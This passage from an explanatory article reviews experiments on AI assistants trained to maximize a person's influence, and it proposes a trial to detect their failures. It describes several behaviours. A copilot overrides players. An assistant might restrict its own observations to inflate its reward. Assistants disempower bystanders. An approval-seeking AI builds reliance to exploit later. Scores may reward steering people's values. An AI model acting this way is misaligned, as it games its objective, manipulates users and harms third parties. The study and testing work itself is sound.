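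They disagree mainly about whether the instruction would outweigh the AI's other goals. An influence score can give the AI such a goal. Alice's assistant gains half a point if she stops eating meat, so it also gains by wording its questions to get her to agree to a more persuasive course. Her consent would be better evidence if the designer first removed that incentive from the score or had someone else ask the questions.

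## Testing assistants trained to empower people

Researchers have trained several assistants to increase a person's influence and have tried two with real users. The experiments mostly measure whether an assistant helps people complete a task. The researchers don't report measuring whether people wanted different things afterward, so the worry that influence scores reward changing people's values remains untested.

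### Sharing the controls of a spacecraft

In 2020, Du and colleagues ran what they believed was the first test of an empowerment method with real users. Twenty people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot could override the player's controls. It wasn't given the flags' location, but it had access to the player's last 20 inputs. One version earned a reward for good landings, and the other also earned a small bonus for the player's influence. After 25 practice games, each person played 50 games with each version, without knowing how the two differed.

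Players landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it. With the bonus, they also agreed more strongly that the copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 versus 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They rated their own control higher too, but that difference was not significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions.

The program simulated ten random futures from each position and based the bonus on how far apart the lander's final positions were. The copilot learned to steady the lander, which made it easier to fly. But the player and the copilot control the same thrusters, so this measure can't separate the player's influence from the copilot's. Players' comments suggested that they had gained stability but lost some control over moving left and right.

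When Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player, who was trying to land, and hovered instead. The bonus probably discouraged landing because it rewards open options, and a craft on the ground can't go anywhere else.

A simulation also compared maximizing a person's influence with guessing the person's goal. Four blocks that only the assistant could move boxed in a person at the center of a grid. An assistant that knew that the goal was one of two places succeeded in every trial, and the person needed 2.6 steps on average. When the true goal was missing from its list of possible goals, it succeeded in only 55% of trials. Sometimes it put a block on the goal, and the person waited beside the block and gave it no further clues. An assistant that maximized the person's influence always succeeded, but the person needed 4.8 steps. Maximizing influence was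 therefore safer when the assistant might guess wrong, though it was slower when the assistant could guess well.

### A learned estimate of influence

Simulating random futures works poorly in more complicated environments. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* trains neural networks instead. One network is given a situation, the person's action and several possible later situations, and learns to pick the one that actually followed. A second network learns the same task without being given the action. The assistant's reward is the first network's score for the situation that followed minus the second's, so it is high when knowing the action makes the outcome much easier to recognize.

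The main test used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate human players took the person's place. In three kitchens, the new method earned 21% to 40% more reward than a helper that acted at random. Du and colleagues' method did no better than the random helper in any of the three.

The estimate covers only what the person does, so it misses options that people value but rarely use. The assistant also has to observe the person's actions, and according to the paper, an assistant that can restrict its own observations might do so to raise its reward.

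The experiment could not have detected a change in values, because the imitation cook has a fixed response to every situation. But a designer who repeats the experiment could check whether the assistant leads the cook into situations where the cook chooses more randomly, since effective empowerment can reward that.

### Writing only the predictable code

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applies effective empowerment to programming. When a programmer's next words are easy to predict, typing them conveys little information, so the assistant should write them and stop when the next words become uncertain. The training method has three steps:

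1. Pick a random point in an existing program.
2. Use a language model to estimate how likely the words after that point are.
3. Find the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold, and train the assistant to write that much and then stop.

The probability of the words that actually follow gives a rough estimate of the entropy of the programmer's next action, and that entropy is only an upper limit on effective empowerment. The training never measures what programmers can do after the assistant has written its part.

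The method also treats predictable text as unimportant. If most programmers forget to limit login attempts, the assistant will predict code without a limit and write it, although the omission matters for security. The assistant would leave a variable's name to the programmer because the name is harder to predict, even though it seldom matters.

In a simulation with 554 competition problems, another language model played the programmer. It solved 192% more problems on average with the assistant trained to empower people than with assistants whose training had ignored predictability.

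Eighteen people then took part in a double-blind study. Each spent 25 minutes alone on a Python problem and 15 minutes on it with each of two assistants. One had the new training, and the other was the same model without it, limited to short suggestions.

| Result | New training | No extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
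| Average length of a suggestion | 44 characters | 82 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

These results show that people liked the assistant and kept more of what it wrote. They are weaker evidence that stopping at decisions was the reason, because the other assistant interrupted more often and wrote nearly twice as much each time. The simulation included comparison assistants trained to write short continuations, but the user study did not. The minimum probability for a continuation was also about 80% in the simulation but only about 6% in the user study, so the assistant that people tried made much less certain guesses.

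The study doesn't show whether people came to depend on the assistant, because they worked alone only before they had used it.

### People the assistant does not serve

An assistant that increases one person's influence may reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated people on a five-by-five grid. A user and a bystander walk toward separate goals, with walls and boxes in their way. The assistant's reward is the user's effective empowerment over the next three steps, which the program estimates by simulating possible futures. For comparison, the researchers trained other assistants to guess the user's goal and help with it.

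After training, they compared the bystander's influence with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table shows how often the bystander had less influence with the trained assistant. Each row covers 100 layouts.

| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's influence | Trained to guess the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
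| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The paper's headline range of 27–96% covers both objectives. For the influence objective alone, the range is 27–56%.

In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the game. In another, it left the bystander boxed into a corner because the user's goals never appeared there. The second case counts as a loss only because the baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random, which sometimes frees the bystander. The bystander lost no influence compared with having an assistant that does nothing. The definition also counts drops of any size, so these percentages don't show how much influence bystanders lost.

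Yang and colleagues suspect that the assistant seldom froze the bystander because its estimate of the user's influence assumed that the bystander moved at random. If so, a more accurate model of the bystander could give the assistant a reason to freeze them, and the result, which looks encouraging for influence scores, may not hold.

In a preliminary experiment, the researchers rewarded the assistant for the sum of both people's influence. In the 106 layouts where the original objective had reduced the bystander's influence, the new objective increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Heitzig and Potham's formula for whole populations also counts everyone and gives extra weight to those with the least influence, so these grids would be a natural place to test it.

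### Experiments from 2026

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate influence in much larger environments. They teach an agent many skills and measure how well a network can identify the skill used from its results. A position scores highly if the agent can do many distinguishable things from there. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, agents that sought such positions made tools and built houses at night when enemies appeared.

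These experiments don't test assistants, because the agents increased their own influence. A designer could use the same method to estimate a person's influence, but would have to decide which outcomes count. In Crafter, Ji and colleagues counted only the agent's possessions and left out its health, because control over health includes the ability to make it worse. If an assistant's score included Alice's health, the assistant could raise its score by giving her new ways to damage her health.

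Results for one influence score may not carry over to another. In simulations by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, channel capacity and goal revelation ranked different situations highest 42% of the time, even though the setup favored agreement because every outcome was a possible goal and there were no trivial details to control.

Heitzig and Potham have announced a companion paper that will estimate their score at scale and test it, but no results seem to be public yet. They also call for independent researchers to look for ways the whole approach could fail.

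### People who use ordinary assistants

Companies train today's chatbots on other goals, so the chatbots' effects on users don't test influence scores, but those effects can show which kinds of harm to look for. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study led by Mrinank Sharma, examines patterns of disempowerment in real use of language models. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) is about people relying on these models for subjective personal questions, where users can't check the advice against a known correct answer.

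Records of conversations can't show how much an assistant changed someone, because they leave out what the person would have done without it. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner may have already decided. Reliance on an assistant can also build up too slowly to notice in any single conversation.

A model by Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, shows how this could happen. A person follows an AI's advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. After each exchange, the probability becomes

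new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0.02, someone who starts by ignoring the advice follows it 39% of the time after five exchanges and 71% of the time after 15.

An AI rewarded for the person's approval in each exchange may gain by building reliance first and using it later, if the relationship lasts long enough. In Oberman's worked example, the best policy never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does so in sessions of 16. This is a mathematical result about approval, and nobody has shown that a trained assistant behaves this way. Still, a short trial could miss the problem completely. Checking individual messages could miss it too, because a message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person was already going to do.

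### A test plan

The two user studies had 20 and 18 participants, who used each assistant for 50 games or 15 minutes. To look for the faults of influence scores, a designer needs a larger, longer trial with three randomly assigned groups. One group gets the assistant trained on the influence score, another gets the same assistant trained without that score, and the third gets no assistant. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of training on the score, and the third group provides a baseline without AI.

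The designer should set the failure thresholds before the trial starts and run the tests with simulated people first, because an assistant that fails could do real damage.

| Test | What to measure | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences before and after | How each person rates a fixed list of outcomes | Ratings change more than in the control groups, in a direction that raises the score |
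| Performance without the AI | Success at the same kinds of task after the assistant has gone | People do worse alone than the group that never had an assistant |
| No instruction | What happens to people who ask for nothing, and to those around them | They end up worse off than with no assistant |
| Arbitrary commands | Everything that changes after a choice between equivalent options | The choice has consequences that it would not have without the assistant |

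#### Preferences before and after

Someone other than the assistant should collect the ratings. The designer should compare each person's answers with their own earlier ones, because opposite changes could cancel out in the group's average.

People also change their minds on their own. Suppose 10% of the control group has a new favorite dish after a month, and the designer wants to detect a rise to 20%. The test then needs about 200 people in each group by the usual statistical standards.

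The direction of change to look for in people's tastes depends on the score. A large change may also come from good teaching, so the designer needs to check whether tastes are moving toward whatever suits the assistant. One way, as in the test for intent, is to train one copy of the assistant in a kitchen that reliably cooks fish well and another in a kitchen that reliably cooks meat well. People may come to like whatever their kitchen cooks well even if nobody steers them, so the assistant fails only if their tastes follow the kitchen more closely than they do with the control assistant.

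#### Performance without the AI

Each person should work alone before the trial and again after it. Some users should lose the assistant suddenly, while others get an orderly handover. Suppose everyone can complete 60% of tasks alone at the start. If, two months later, the group without an assistant completes 70% and the assistant's users complete 55%, the assistant fails the test. If its users complete 62%, they have lost no ability but have missed most of the improvement that comes with practice. The designer should decide before the trial whether that result is acceptable.

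The trial should last as long as people would normally use the assistant, and the assistant should keep its memory between sessions if it will do so after release. Oberman proves that resetting the memory often enough removes the assistant's incentive to make people rely on it. An assistant that is harmless in a trial with frequent resets may therefore make people rely on it once they use it without resets.

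After release, a designer could also monitor what people achieve with the assistant. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a measure that needs only two numbers from the records. One is p, the share of sessions in which people attain the goal they are pursuing. The other is q, the share of all possible goals that an average session satisfies, whether or not anyone was pursuing them. Goal revelation is then at least

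p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, this is 1.2 bits. A decline while p is above q would be a warning that people are losing the ability to get what they want. But the measure takes people's goals as given, so it could rise if the assistant led them to pursue easier ones. It also can't replace the test without the AI, because people could score well while losing the ability to manage alone.

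#### No instruction

The designer should have some participants keep the assistant around without instructing it, to catch behavior like propping Alice's door open when she forgets to ask. The designer should judge their situation by outcomes that the influence score doesn't use, such as money, safety and free time.

The same test should include bystanders. Comparing how they fare with the trained assistant, an inactive one and a random one would show whether the trained assistant took something from them or only failed to help.

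#### Arbitrary commands

In this test, people toss a coin to choose between options that they rate equally, such as two buttons that turn on the same lamp. The coin toss makes the choice independent of everything else, so any consistent difference in what happens later must be caused by which button they press. The assistant fails if pressing one of the buttons starts to delete photographs or determine who gets a table at a restaurant.

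Commands that match a person's values need a separate check, because Harms's original formula rewards an assistant for causing ruin when it receives one. In a simulation, the designer knows the principals' values and can have principals sometimes ask for what they want and sometimes for something else. The assistant fails if principals fare worse when they ask for what they want than when they ask for something else.

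Destructive obedience would pass that check. To detect it, the designer can show the results to people who would have given a different order. The assistant fails if these people rate its results clearly lower than those of the control assistant carrying out the same order.
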